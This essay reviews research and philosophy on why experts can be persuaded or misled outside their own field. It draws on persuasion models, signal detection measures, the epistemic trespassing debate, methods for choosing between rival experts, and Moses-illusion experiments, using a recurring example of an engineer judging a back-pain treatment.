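# Why technical experts can be persuaded outside their field: the evidence on expertise and manipulation

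## What expertise, persuasion and manipulation mean

Domain expertise is tested knowledge and skill in a particular field. Psychologists and philosophers study how far it protects people against false claims inside and outside that field. For example, a structural engineer with twenty years of practice might hear a fluent case for an unproven back-pain treatment. The speaker describes a mechanism, cites trials and has an answer to every question. The engineer would notice a bad load calculation within minutes but can find nothing wrong here. The argument may be sound, or the flaw may lie in how researchers chose patients for the trials, which takes training the engineer never had to spot. A pitch for a complicated pension product could leave the engineer in the same position.

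### Expertise

*Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* defines expertise as the knowledge and ability, developed over time, to give accurate information in a specific domain. Credentials indicate expertise, but people can have either without the other. The engineer's licence is good evidence of knowledge about bridges, but it doesn't show any knowledge of back problems.

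Intelligence is different from expertise, though it does seem to help people spot false news. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, describe work by Pennycook and Rand using the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how far people think analytically. High scorers told real news from fake more accurately than low scorers, whichever political side the story favoured. On a rival account, people with strong reasoning skills use them to defend what they already believe. Neither view settles the engineer's case, because judging a clinical trial takes specialised knowledge that judging a political headline seldom requires.

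General education may protect people from misinformation less than one would expect. Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, asked 150 academic researchers why people believe misinformation. Fewer than half agreed that lack of education was a reason, while 93% agreed that partisanship was. These are informed opinions about the general public, not measurements, but they are a reason to doubt that a degree offers general protection.

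Self-perceived expertise is how much a person believes they know about a field. It can grow even when their actual knowledge does not, and some people even overclaim, which means they claim to know things that do not exist. A clever, well-educated engineer may be confident about medicine and still have no domain expertise in it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines persuasion as "any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication". With changes in belief and action added, this is the ordinary broad sense of the word, and it applies whether or not the reasons were good. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them. That definition works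 well when the audience can evaluate the reasons. An engineer judging claims outside engineering can see the reasons but cannot test them, so the broad definition is safer for experts outside their field.

Rhetoric is the craft of persuading through speech and writing. People can use it to support true or false claims, and it has never relied on argument alone. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* recounts that Aristotle discussed the speaker's authority and credibility as a means of persuasion in the fourth century BCE.

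Manipulation is harder to define. A workable definition is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. If manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, since the target can see them. Trickery can explain guilt trips, which trick people into feeling more guilt than they should, but it has trouble with nagging and peer pressure. Pressure covers those two but leaves out lies told without pressure. If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, so does wearing a good suit to a job interview.

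Claudia Mills's version of the trickery account fits the engineer's situation best. In her view, a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". The encyclopedia also lists the tactic of making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. Experts outside their field are especially exposed to this tactic. An engineer ought to have some doubts about their own medical judgement, which makes it difficult to tell a manipulator who exploits the doubt from an honest adviser who points it out.

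So persuading an expert is not the same as manipulating one, even when the expert ends up believing something false. Suppose a sincere doctor has misread the trials and persuades the engineer of a false claim. On Mills's account this doctor manipulates nobody, though philosophers who ask only whether the reasons are in fact bad might disagree. An expert can also be manipulated into a good choice. If a salesman invents a deadline to rush the engineer into a treatment that works, Massimo Renzo's account counts that as manipulation, because it leads someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. An experiment that records experts accepting false claims has therefore measured error. To call the result manipulation, one would also have to know what the speaker knew and how the influence worked.

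Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should mention intent. In the survey by Altay and colleagues, 43% of the researchers chose "false and misleading information", and another 30% chose the same words with "spread unintentionally" added. Leaving intent out is useful because the definition then covers both the sincere doctor's mistake and a swindler's lie, and the engineer has to cope with both.

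### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo developed their model to explain conflicting results from decades of experiments. Attributing a message to an expert sometimes made it more persuasive, sometimes made no difference and sometimes backfired. They proposed that people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments and evaluate them. On the peripheral route, they respond to a cue, such as a title, a likeable speaker or the number of arguments, without examining the content. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and how carefully a person thinks about a message ("elaboration") depends on motivation and ability. Personal relevance raises motivation. Ability depends on whether the message is understandable, whether anything distracts the listener, and how much the listener already knows about the topic.

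Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model contrasts effortful study of a message with the use of simple rules, such as the rule that experts are usually right (Chaiken, 1980, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*). Rules save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken predicted that people would drop them when accuracy mattered. She tested this by giving 207 undergraduates an interview transcript in which a likeable or unlikeable administrator offered two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours or for a trimester system. Students who expected to discuss that topic at a later session changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likeable speaker, regardless of the number of arguments.

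Chaiken varied how much the students cared, but the engineer already cares and lacks the ability to check. Petty and Cacioppo write that a highly motivated person who lacks ability may have to rely on simple cues such as the credibility of the source. Two later papers support this. Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, described a novel product to people and credited it to either an expert or a novice inventor. They varied comprehension through reading time in one study and background knowledge in the other. People relied on the inventor's expertise when they understood little, but it had no effect when they understood more. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused an illness. Stronger credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the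 testimony was highly complex.

The jury study was small, with 54 people across four conditions, and neither experiment tested professionals outside their field. Incomprehensible messages also do not always impress people. In a pilot study by Ratneshwar and Chaiken, people blamed the source for such messages and thought less of the source.

Stronger motivation does not necessarily help the engineer either. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, point out that in later versions of Chaiken's model, personal relevance can also make people search harder for cues. They cite an experiment in which people high in "certainty orientation" gave more weight to a source's expertise when the issue mattered to them personally. An engineer with a bad back might therefore study the speaker's qualifications more closely without learning anything more about the trials. Suspicion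 has a similar limit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the two-route model to AI-written messages, notes that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them often start to examine the arguments. An engineer who recognises a sales pitch has a reason to look for the flaw but still lacks the medical knowledge to find it.

Kruglanski and Thompson also dispute the division into two routes. They argue that a credential and an argument are both evidence from which a listener draws a conclusion, and that the supposed routes are special cases of one process. On this view, relying on a cue is not necessarily a lapse. For someone who cannot evaluate a trial, a specialist's agreement may be the best evidence available. But a cue can be present without the quality it usually signals, and a person who cannot check the content has little chance of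 noticing.

The experimental evidence for the theory is also mixed. A multi-site project called Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce a classic finding from Petty and Cacioppo's programme, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then recovered the effect with a revised procedure. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) ran that procedure on 1,219 people in nine locations and found the effect again, but it was much smaller. The two-route account is best read as describing a tendency, so it shouldn't be used to predict what a particular engineer will do.

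### Measuring protection

If expertise protects people, it should help them tell true claims from false ones. The number of false claims they reject doesn't measure this ability, because someone who rejects every claim gets a perfect score. Signal detection theory separates the ability, called discrimination, from response bias, which is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of their truth.

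Let a hit be accepting a true claim and a false alarm be accepting a false one. The formulas, as Batailler and colleagues give them, are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a readiness to accept claims and a positive c a readiness to reject them. (Some studies count the correct spotting of a fake as the hit, which reverses the sign of c.)

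The table applies the formulas to an invented person. The last column assumes that half of all the claims are true.

| Invented case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the field | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Outside the field | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% |
| Outside, after a warning to distrust | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 | 65% |
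| Outside, with severe distrust | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | +1.22 | 58% |

Inside the field, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. Outside it, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. Discrimination is therefore about a third as high outside the field, and the person is also more inclined to say yes.

Suppose somebody warns this person to trust nothing they hear about medicine. The share of false claims they accept falls from 50% to 20%, but the share of true claims they accept also falls, from 80% to 50%. Their d′ is unchanged, so they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. To accept only 5% of false claims, they would have to reject almost four in five true ones. Inside their own field, where their d′ is 2.56, they could be that strict and still accept about 82% of true claims.

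Distrusting everything can still be sensible where nearly every claim is false, as in a junk mail folder. Elsewhere, it makes people reject true claims, an error that is easy to overlook. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that bias leads people to disbelieve truths more often than to believe falsehoods.

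Percentage correct is a poor substitute for the two measures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people on a memory test, one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how readily they say yes. The standard formulas assume that perceptions of true and false items are equally spread out. They also don't work when someone scores 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust such scores. Presenting only false claims is a more serious problem, because the results cannot distinguish a discerning expert from a merely suspicious one.

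### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on people in the engineer's position. Philosophers have argued about when experts may judge matters outside their competence, which Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. Their arguments can set a standard but cannot show how often people fall short of it. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a credential or a line of jargon, but participants usually have little at stake. Studies of historians, judges and doctors at work examine real professional skill, with somewhat less control. Records of fraud victims and deceived scientists involve real stakes but cover only cases that came to light. In the newest studies, paid participants argue with AI systems, and researchers measure how far the participants' views shift. They can also vary how many factual claims a conversation contains.

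## Philosophical arguments about judging outside one's field

An engineer who hears a fluent case for a back-pain treatment can either take a medical specialist's word on whether it works or weigh the argument and decide alone. Philosophers who write about epistemic trespassing object to the second response. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, adds that accepting someone else's testimony is not trespassing, because trespassing means relying on oneself without the basis for doing so. A speaker who explains a treatment's mechanism and cites many trials is asking the engineer to judge the treatment without that basis.

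### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret it well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though he held many mistaken views.

A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skills or both. The engineer may never have seen the back-pain trials and have no training in reading them. A second engineer is good at clinical statistics but hasn't read the trials. A third has read every trial the speaker cited but doesn't know how the choice of patients can distort a result. The third engineer is probably the easiest to mislead, because reading the trials makes people feel prepared to judge them.

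The argument itself has five steps:

1. To answer a question reliably or responsibly, a person needs the evidence and skills that bear on it.
2. The trespasser lacks some of them, because they belong to another field.
3. So the trespasser did not reach an answer in a reliable or responsible way.
4. Learning this gives the trespasser reason to be less confident, unless there is good reason to think the case is an exception.
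5. Good reasons of that kind are rare.

Modesty follows from the fourth step, which depends on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how someone formed a belief rather than about the thing believed. An engineer who discovers a gap in their knowledge of trial design learns that their own opinion of a treatment is a poor guide, but learns nothing about whether the treatment works. This applies equally to an engineer who has dismissed the treatment. In signal detection terms, the argument gives reason to expect low discrimination but no reason to lean towards "no".

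Ballantyne considers the objection that trespassers can rely on their own field's methods in the way a mechanic relies on a quick test. The mechanic has two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test finds nothing, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one without knowing what it would have found. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has good reason to think the quick test reliable for this fault, while people who know that a question also calls for another field's methods have reason to doubt that their own are enough.

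Most trespassers never begin this reasoning. To explain why, Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their ignorance. He adds that some trespassers know enough to feel sure they are not trespassing but not enough to avoid it. This part of the case is a prediction about psychology, so it depends on experimental evidence. The five steps do not depend on it, since they concern only what people should do once they realise they are trespassing.

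Ballantyne also accepts that people can look into anything they like. He objects to confident opinions outside their field, and he thinks it is often better to investigate a question in another field than to adopt a view on it.

### Questions that need several fields

Some trespassing is obvious, as when the chemist Linus Pauling promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne thinks a less visible kind is common among ordinary researchers. It happens when they take on what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or techniques from two or more fields. An expert in any one of those fields can reasonably feel that the question falls within their own.

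His main example is whether people have free will. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers worked on this question with conceptual analysis and thought experiments, and a metaphysician could claim to have the relevant training. Then neuroscientists reported unconscious brain activity that seemed to come before apparently free choices, and experimental philosophers began to study what influences people's intuitions about the thought experiments. After that, a metaphysician's training covered only part of the question.

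The metaphysician could learn the science, as the philosopher Al Mele did, though Ballantyne says few others have. Another option is to retreat to a narrower question, such as whether freedom is compatible with determinism (the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens). Even that question may not be narrow enough, because researchers now run experiments on the intuitions behind the answer, and the idea of a law of nature belongs to the philosophy of science. A safer course is to say only what would follow if neuroscience established a particular result.

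The back-pain treatment also raises a hybridized question. Whether the proposed mechanism puts less load on the spine is partly a question of mechanics, which the engineer may be better placed to judge than the doctor, but it takes clinical trials to show whether patients get better. An engineer who correctly verifies the mechanics could easily feel that they have verified the treatment.

### Three defences

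Ballantyne discusses three ways that trespassers, experts who pass judgment outside their field, might justify staying confident. He accepts all three in principle but thinks people can rarely use them.

The first defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on these grounds. He admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but holds that these do not give them a reliable method. An outsider would need testimony from people who know the field, or a good deal of study, to reach the same verdict about an active science. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning only convinces people who already think the field is worthless. A psychologist could use it to dismiss religion or critical theory as cognitive bias and status-seeking. The objection seems right, and it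 is a reason to use this defence even more sparingly than Ballantyne does.

A trespasser might instead claim that evidence from their own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that someone with a conclusive argument should be able to explain why the specialists still disagree.

He expects the most common defence to be that skills transfer, for example that scientific training teaches critical thinking, which works everywhere. He responds with experiments. In a 1941 study, boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light and makes the target appear to be somewhere else. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it. So a principle can carry over when the new task closely resembles the old one. In another study, people who solved a brain-teaser about medicine failed on a version about warfare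 with the same structure. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three quarters answered with a number.

Ballantyne draws two reasons for doubt from this. Outsiders have no track record in the new field to show that their skills still work there. General advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is also hard to follow without the background knowledge needed to think of the alternatives. The engineer knows that a trial can mislead but cannot list the ways this one might. Even someone whose skills did transfer would still lack the field's evidence.

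The experiments he describes give the argument less support than it needs. Most tested children or puzzle-solvers, though one tested professional historians, who had to make sense of conflicting documents from the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did better than the other historians, but the historians as a group still outperformed high-school students. Moving from one branch of history to another is a much smaller change than moving from engineering to medicine, so these studies can't show how much of an experienced engineer's judgement would carry over to another field.

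Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require experts to trespass, or judge matters outside their own field. He suggests they do so with help from colleagues in the other field. If such a colleague tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has better grounds for believing it. He calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. It helps only if the outsider has picked a colleague who represents the field well. Ballantyne acknowledges this difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

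### Neighbours and useful outsiders

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson replied in 2022 that crossing into other fields is warranted more often than Ballantyne allows. According to Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, one of Watson's points is that experts do nothing wrong by questioning conclusions in a closely related field. Fields overlap, and competence in one often brings some competence in the next. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, which requires a well-nourished patient. The haematologist in charge knows that this patient cannot absorb enough food and rejects the plan. The haematologist has overruled a specialist without claiming to know more about cancer, and a hospital would be more dangerous if nobody could do this.

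Levy deals with such cases by defining trespassing more narrowly. On his account, experts trespass only when they settle a question outside their competence by assessing the evidence themselves, so asking a question or raising a doubt is harmless. This definition seems better because it lets the engineer ask how many patients dropped out of a trial, but not conclude that the treatment works. Watson's point still matters for people in neighbouring fields, who can settle more questions than Ballantyne suggests. But they have to know where the fields stop overlapping, and a fluent speaker can lead them past that point without their noticing.

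In a more hostile reply, *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides which group owns a question. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith points out that Dawkins has made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and that clergy and sociologists might have as good a claim to it as philosophers. Communities of experts largely certify themselves. Smith thinks some of them are "squatters" who occupy a field without having the knowledge they claim, and he accuses one school of macroeconomists of doing so for decades.

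Smith also lists benefits that he says Ballantyne ignores. Outsiders bring new ideas. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group produced more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders also create competition, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. They are also under less pressure to agree with a field's consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later adopted her position.

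Most of this is compatible with Ballantyne's argument. A roofer with a good idea for skaters has investigated and proposed something, which Ballantyne allows, and the skaters can test it. An idea can also be novel without being accurate. The two writers disagree mainly about outsiders who are confident that a field is wrong, and both argue from chosen examples, Ballantyne from famous scientists who embarrassed themselves and Smith from outsiders who were right. Neither estimates how often outsiders who contradict a field are correct, though Smith admits that the pandemic also produced many cranks. Smith's question about ownership is harder to answer. If a field has gone bad, its members are the wrong people to ask, and an outsider has trouble telling a bad field from a sound one they don't understand.

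### What experts owe their listeners

Trespassing also affects the people who listen. Satta discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts speaking outside their field should make this clear whenever listeners might think they are speaking as experts. Gerken's examples are a meteorologist who answers an interviewer's question about marine life, and a psychologist of colour vision who comments in court on a defendant's troubled social background.

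Satta accepts the guideline for the interview but thinks it is too weak for the courtroom, where expert witnesses shouldn't make such claims at all. Satta sees a plausible risk, but cites no experiment showing, that after hours of testimony jurors are more likely to remember that a witness was an expert than which sentence came with a disclaimer. Courts are also supposed to admit only qualified opinion, so when a judge lets the witness continue, jurors have reason to think the witness is qualified despite the disclaimer.

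His main case is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face during an escape attempt in 1988. The jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. A psychologist with no medical training testified for the prosecution that most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva. An orthopaedic surgeon who had started researching AIDS on her own also said that documented cases existed. A virologist who directed an HIV research programme testified for the defence that nobody had shown such transmission. An appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to believe the prosecution's witnesses.

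Satta argues that the jurors knew enough to judge whether the surgeon was speaking within his expertise, because people don't need medical training to know that orthopaedic surgery and virology are different fields. However, an infectious-disease physician, speaking much closer to his own field, also told the jury that the risk was low but "certainly not zero", and the jury might have convicted on his testimony alone.

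Croce and Marsili argue in *Misplaced trust in expertise* that people who believe false scientific claims often do trust experts, but the wrong ones. A careful listener may discover that a fake expert has no real competence, but trespassers, who are experts speaking outside their field, have real degrees and achievements. Their example is Shiva Ayyadurai, who has a doctorate in biological engineering and told a large audience that vitamin C and hydroxychloroquine could cure COVID-19. Anyone who checked his qualifications would have found them genuine, and "biological engineering" sounds close enough to medicine to seem relevant. Croce and Marsili conclude that people who trust a trespasser are partly to blame, and that how much depends on how visible the warning signs were.

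*Friend or Foe?* (2023) recommends treating trespassers more charitably and using public education to help people tell correct information from false. This relies heavily on listeners to judge what they hear, though they may have no way to check it.

### Choosing between rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind, and Goldman wanted to show that it need not be. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts.

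Goldman defines novices as people who have no opinions about the subject or don't trust the ones they have, so they don't use their own opinions to judge experts. Scientists can judge a colleague against their own views, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. They can also rely on other scientists they have already judged this way, which is indirect calibration. An expert from another field doesn't fit neatly into either group. An engineer, for example, ought to behave as a novice about back pain but is used to judging colleagues directly. If the engineer judges two doctors the same way, the one who happens to share the engineer's amateur opinion will seem better.

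Goldman proposes five sources of evidence that novices could use to judge experts. Levy argues that none works as Goldman hoped, because using them properly requires the expertise the novice lacks. This raises the question of whether an expert from another field would use each source better than a novice would.

A novice who can't follow a debate between experts may still notice which side answers objections better. Levy replies that this rewards debating skill, and that a well-prepared advocate will look better than a specialist who debates badly. An expert from another field has an advantage over the novice only where the argument relies on methods the expert knows. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson allows for this in her ranking of whose testimony deserves weight, which Satta reproduces. She places a statistician who judges a field's use of statistics above other outside scientists but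 below people trained in the field. On the rest of the argument, a good debater can persuade the outside expert as easily as anyone else, and the expert may be less aware of that risk.

**Agreement from other experts.** Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they formed their opinions independently. A hundred followers who would have agreed with their leader whatever the leader said add no evidence. Dissenters therefore tend to claim that a consensus is groupthink. Levy points out that scientists depend on one another all the time, and that judging when they do so too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. A working scientist at least knows that such dependence is normal and won't mistake it for a conspiracy. But the right amount varies even between branches of one discipline, so knowing what is normal in physics may mislead someone about glaciology.

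**Appraisal by people who can judge experts.** This includes credentials, which an outside expert can probably interpret better than a layperson can, for example by noticing that an impressive professor has never published on the subject in dispute. More usefully, the engineer may have a colleague in biomechanics whose judgement has proved sound on shared projects, and who knows which back specialists are good. Relying on such a colleague is close to indirect calibration and is probably the outsider's biggest advantage. It gives little protection against what Croce and Marsili call rogue experts, who have the right training but make claims that the evidence does not support.

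**Interests and biases.** Scientists know how grants and the pressure to publish can bias research, so they may ask better questions about funding. But according to Levy, each side accuses the other of being compromised, and a novice cannot weigh one incentive against another. Knowing the system might even make scientists too cynical about sound work in other fields.

**Track records.** When results are obvious, as when a car's new brakes work, a layperson can judge them as well as an engineer can. It is much harder to tell whether the old brakes needed replacing, and Levy thinks most long-running disputes are like that. Neither a layperson nor an engineer can judge results when the specialists disagree about what counts as success.

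The outsider's advantages are therefore real but uneven, and they come mainly from knowing how research works and whom to ask. Levy concludes, more bleakly, that a novice who uses these checks to settle a serious dispute is making judgements that need expertise, which is as unreliable as trespassing. In practice, he says, people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so the same checks lead people with good starting sources to good experts and leave people with bad ones worse off. This may be too pessimistic about cases like the Weeks trial, where comparing job titles would have helped, but it fits better where both sides have distinguished people.

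### The feeling of understanding

C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) describes how a persuader can make people stop checking. People do not have time to investigate everything, so they need some sign that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen argues that they use the feeling of clarity, the sense that everything now makes sense, as that sign. They keep thinking while they are confused and move on once the matter feels clear.

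The feeling of clarity usually accompanies real understanding, so relying on it makes sense. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, explain new cases quickly and pass the explanation on. But a system of ideas that gives people these experiences without the understanding will produce the same feeling. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation for every event, and bureaucratic scores and rankings, which make complicated things easy to compare. This false sense of clarity persists because people who feel that a matter is clear stop looking for evidence that it isn't.

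Nguyen suggests treating clarity that comes too easily as a warning, much as people learn to be wary of food engineered to be delicious. The drawback is that good teachers also make things clear. Nguyen describes a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often it works. If he is right, though, experts may have a particular weakness. An engineer has felt structures "click" thousands of times and has usually been right. That experience is a good reason to trust the feeling about bridges, but it could also make the feeling more convincing than it should be when the subject is spines.

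### Arguments one cannot rebut

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, draws a more drastic conclusion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He recalls finding Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world obviously right, then finding Velikovsky's critics obviously right, then being persuaded by the replies to the critics, and so on. Alexander decided that how convincing he found an argument about ancient history was no guide to whether it was true, so he stopped acting on such arguments and went back to what historians generally believe.

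The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance that the argument convinces if the claim is true ÷ chance that it convinces if the claim is false)

If false claims come with arguments that sound just as good as those for true ones, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Failing to find a flaw is then no reason to accept the conclusion. Outside their field, the invented person in the earlier table accepted 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, which gives a fraction of 1.6. A claim that started at 10% likely would rise to about 15%. Inside their field, the fraction was 9, and the same claim would rise to 50%.

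If five independent arguments each multiplied the odds of a claim by 1.6, they would raise its probability from 10% to about 54%. But five arguments from one advocate are not independent, since the advocate chose them and may have done so because outsiders can't answer them.

The rule blocks true arguments as well as false ones. Somebody who had applied it to masks early in 2020 would have found Tufekci's case persuasive, remembered that persuasive cases are easy to make, and stuck with guidance that the authorities later changed. The rule can't make an exception for surprising claims that are true, because an outsider can't tell them from false ones. Alexander accepts this. He is glad that some people never learn the helplessness, because they find out when something everybody believes is wrong, even though they are also more likely to fall for nonsense. He applies the rule only where he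 has reason to distrust his own judgement.

The rule does less damage if outsiders take arguments they can't answer to someone who could, as in Ballantyne's easement. The engineer can ask a clinical researcher to check the back-pain trials for a flaw. The engineer can still come to accept a true and surprising claim this way, provided that the researcher doesn't reject it out of habit.

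## Experiments comparing people inside and outside their field

Psychologists have tested whether specialists catch errors that outsiders miss. The cleanest experiments give the same people questions from their own field and from another. If specialists in two subjects each do better in their own, the reason can't be that one group is cleverer or more careful.

### Errors that people know enough to catch

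In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to answer questions from both subjects while watching for errors. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were gold prospectors. A biology question, quoted in The Conversation, asked how many atoms of oxygen water contains besides its "two atoms of helium". Biology students were less likely than history students to answer biology questions with false premises, and the reverse was true for history. Students were also less likely to repeat an error from their own field on a later test.

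*Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* (Marsh, Cantor and Brashier, 2016), a review of this research, reports that the experts missed about a third of the errors, although some psychologists had predicted that real experts would not make such mistakes. To check whether the students were skimming past the false words, the experimenters bolded and underlined the key terms. The experts still missed errors, and the highlighting helped them no more than it helped the non-experts.

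These mistakes are examples of the Moses illusion, which gets its name from a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark. People usually reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In the original experiments, Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might have something wrong with them, but about 80% still missed the error in the Moses question, according to The Conversation. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that people missed the error 52.3% of the time on average across four such questions. This fell to 26.5% when the experimenters instead asked whether statements beginning with the false word were true.

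Psychologists call the underlying failure knowledge neglect, which means having the relevant knowledge and not using it. The same people give the right answer when asked directly who built the ark, so they aren't ignorant of it. Teaching more chemistry to the biologist who passes over the helium would not help, because that biologist already has the relevant knowledge, unlike the engineer who can't judge a clinical trial.

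The usual explanation is that people accept a word that is close enough to the one they expect. Everyday speech contains so many slips and unfinished phrases that a listener who checked every word against memory could not keep up. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so people miss the substitution, but they notice it when the name is Nixon. Beucler (2025), in *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, also traces the illusion to how closely the two words are related in meaning, and argues that a correct intuition competes with an incorrect one. That would fit the finding that expertise reduces the illusion without eliminating it, since a biologist presumably has a stronger sense of what belongs in water. It also suggests that experts should worry about errors in their own field that closely resemble the right answer. A structural engineer would probably notice a beam made of an obviously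 unsuitable material but might miss the wrong grade of steel.

The graduate students knew they were looking for errors, whereas experts at work usually aren't looking for them. This matters because Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people catch more false questions when such questions are common. An expert reading a document from a trusted colleague expects few errors and might catch fewer than the students did. But a working expert may have more to lose from a mistake than a student answering quiz questions, so the one-third figure is only a rough guide to how experts perform at work.

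Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested ordinary readers on stories that contained errors, such as a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean. Some pressed a key whenever they noticed an error. They caught about a third of the errors and also flagged about a fifth of the sentences without errors. Those rates give a d′ (the measure of discrimination introduced earlier) of about 0.4, half that of the invented engineer outside their field. These readers caught 35% of the errors about well-known facts and 31% of those about obscure ones, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%, according to an estimate in The Conversation.

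The same researchers tried several remedies, and some made matters worse. Slowing down a recorded story to give listeners more time led them to repeat more of its errors on a later test. Printing the critical information in red had a similar effect, because readers paid more attention to the errors without checking them. Readers picked up less misinformation when they acted as fact-checkers, either by editing the story and marking inaccurate statements or by judging it sentence by sentence, though both groups still missed many errors. Time and attention seem to help only when people use them to compare a claim with what they already know.

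Disregarding false information takes effort, and distraction can prevent it. Marsh and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone in which people read reports of two robberies and then chose prison sentences. Red type marked the false details, and the experimenters told readers to evaluate the information carefully. Readers doing a second task at the same time gave sentences about twice as long when the false details made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. Readers without the second task gave similar sentences in both cases.

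### Repeated claims

A persuader can also repeat a false claim until it sounds familiar. People rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Psychologists mostly attribute it to fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Ease is a reasonable cue to truth in daily life, because people hear the true version of a fact more often than any single false version. For example, most people have probably heard that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina more often than they have heard that La Paz is.

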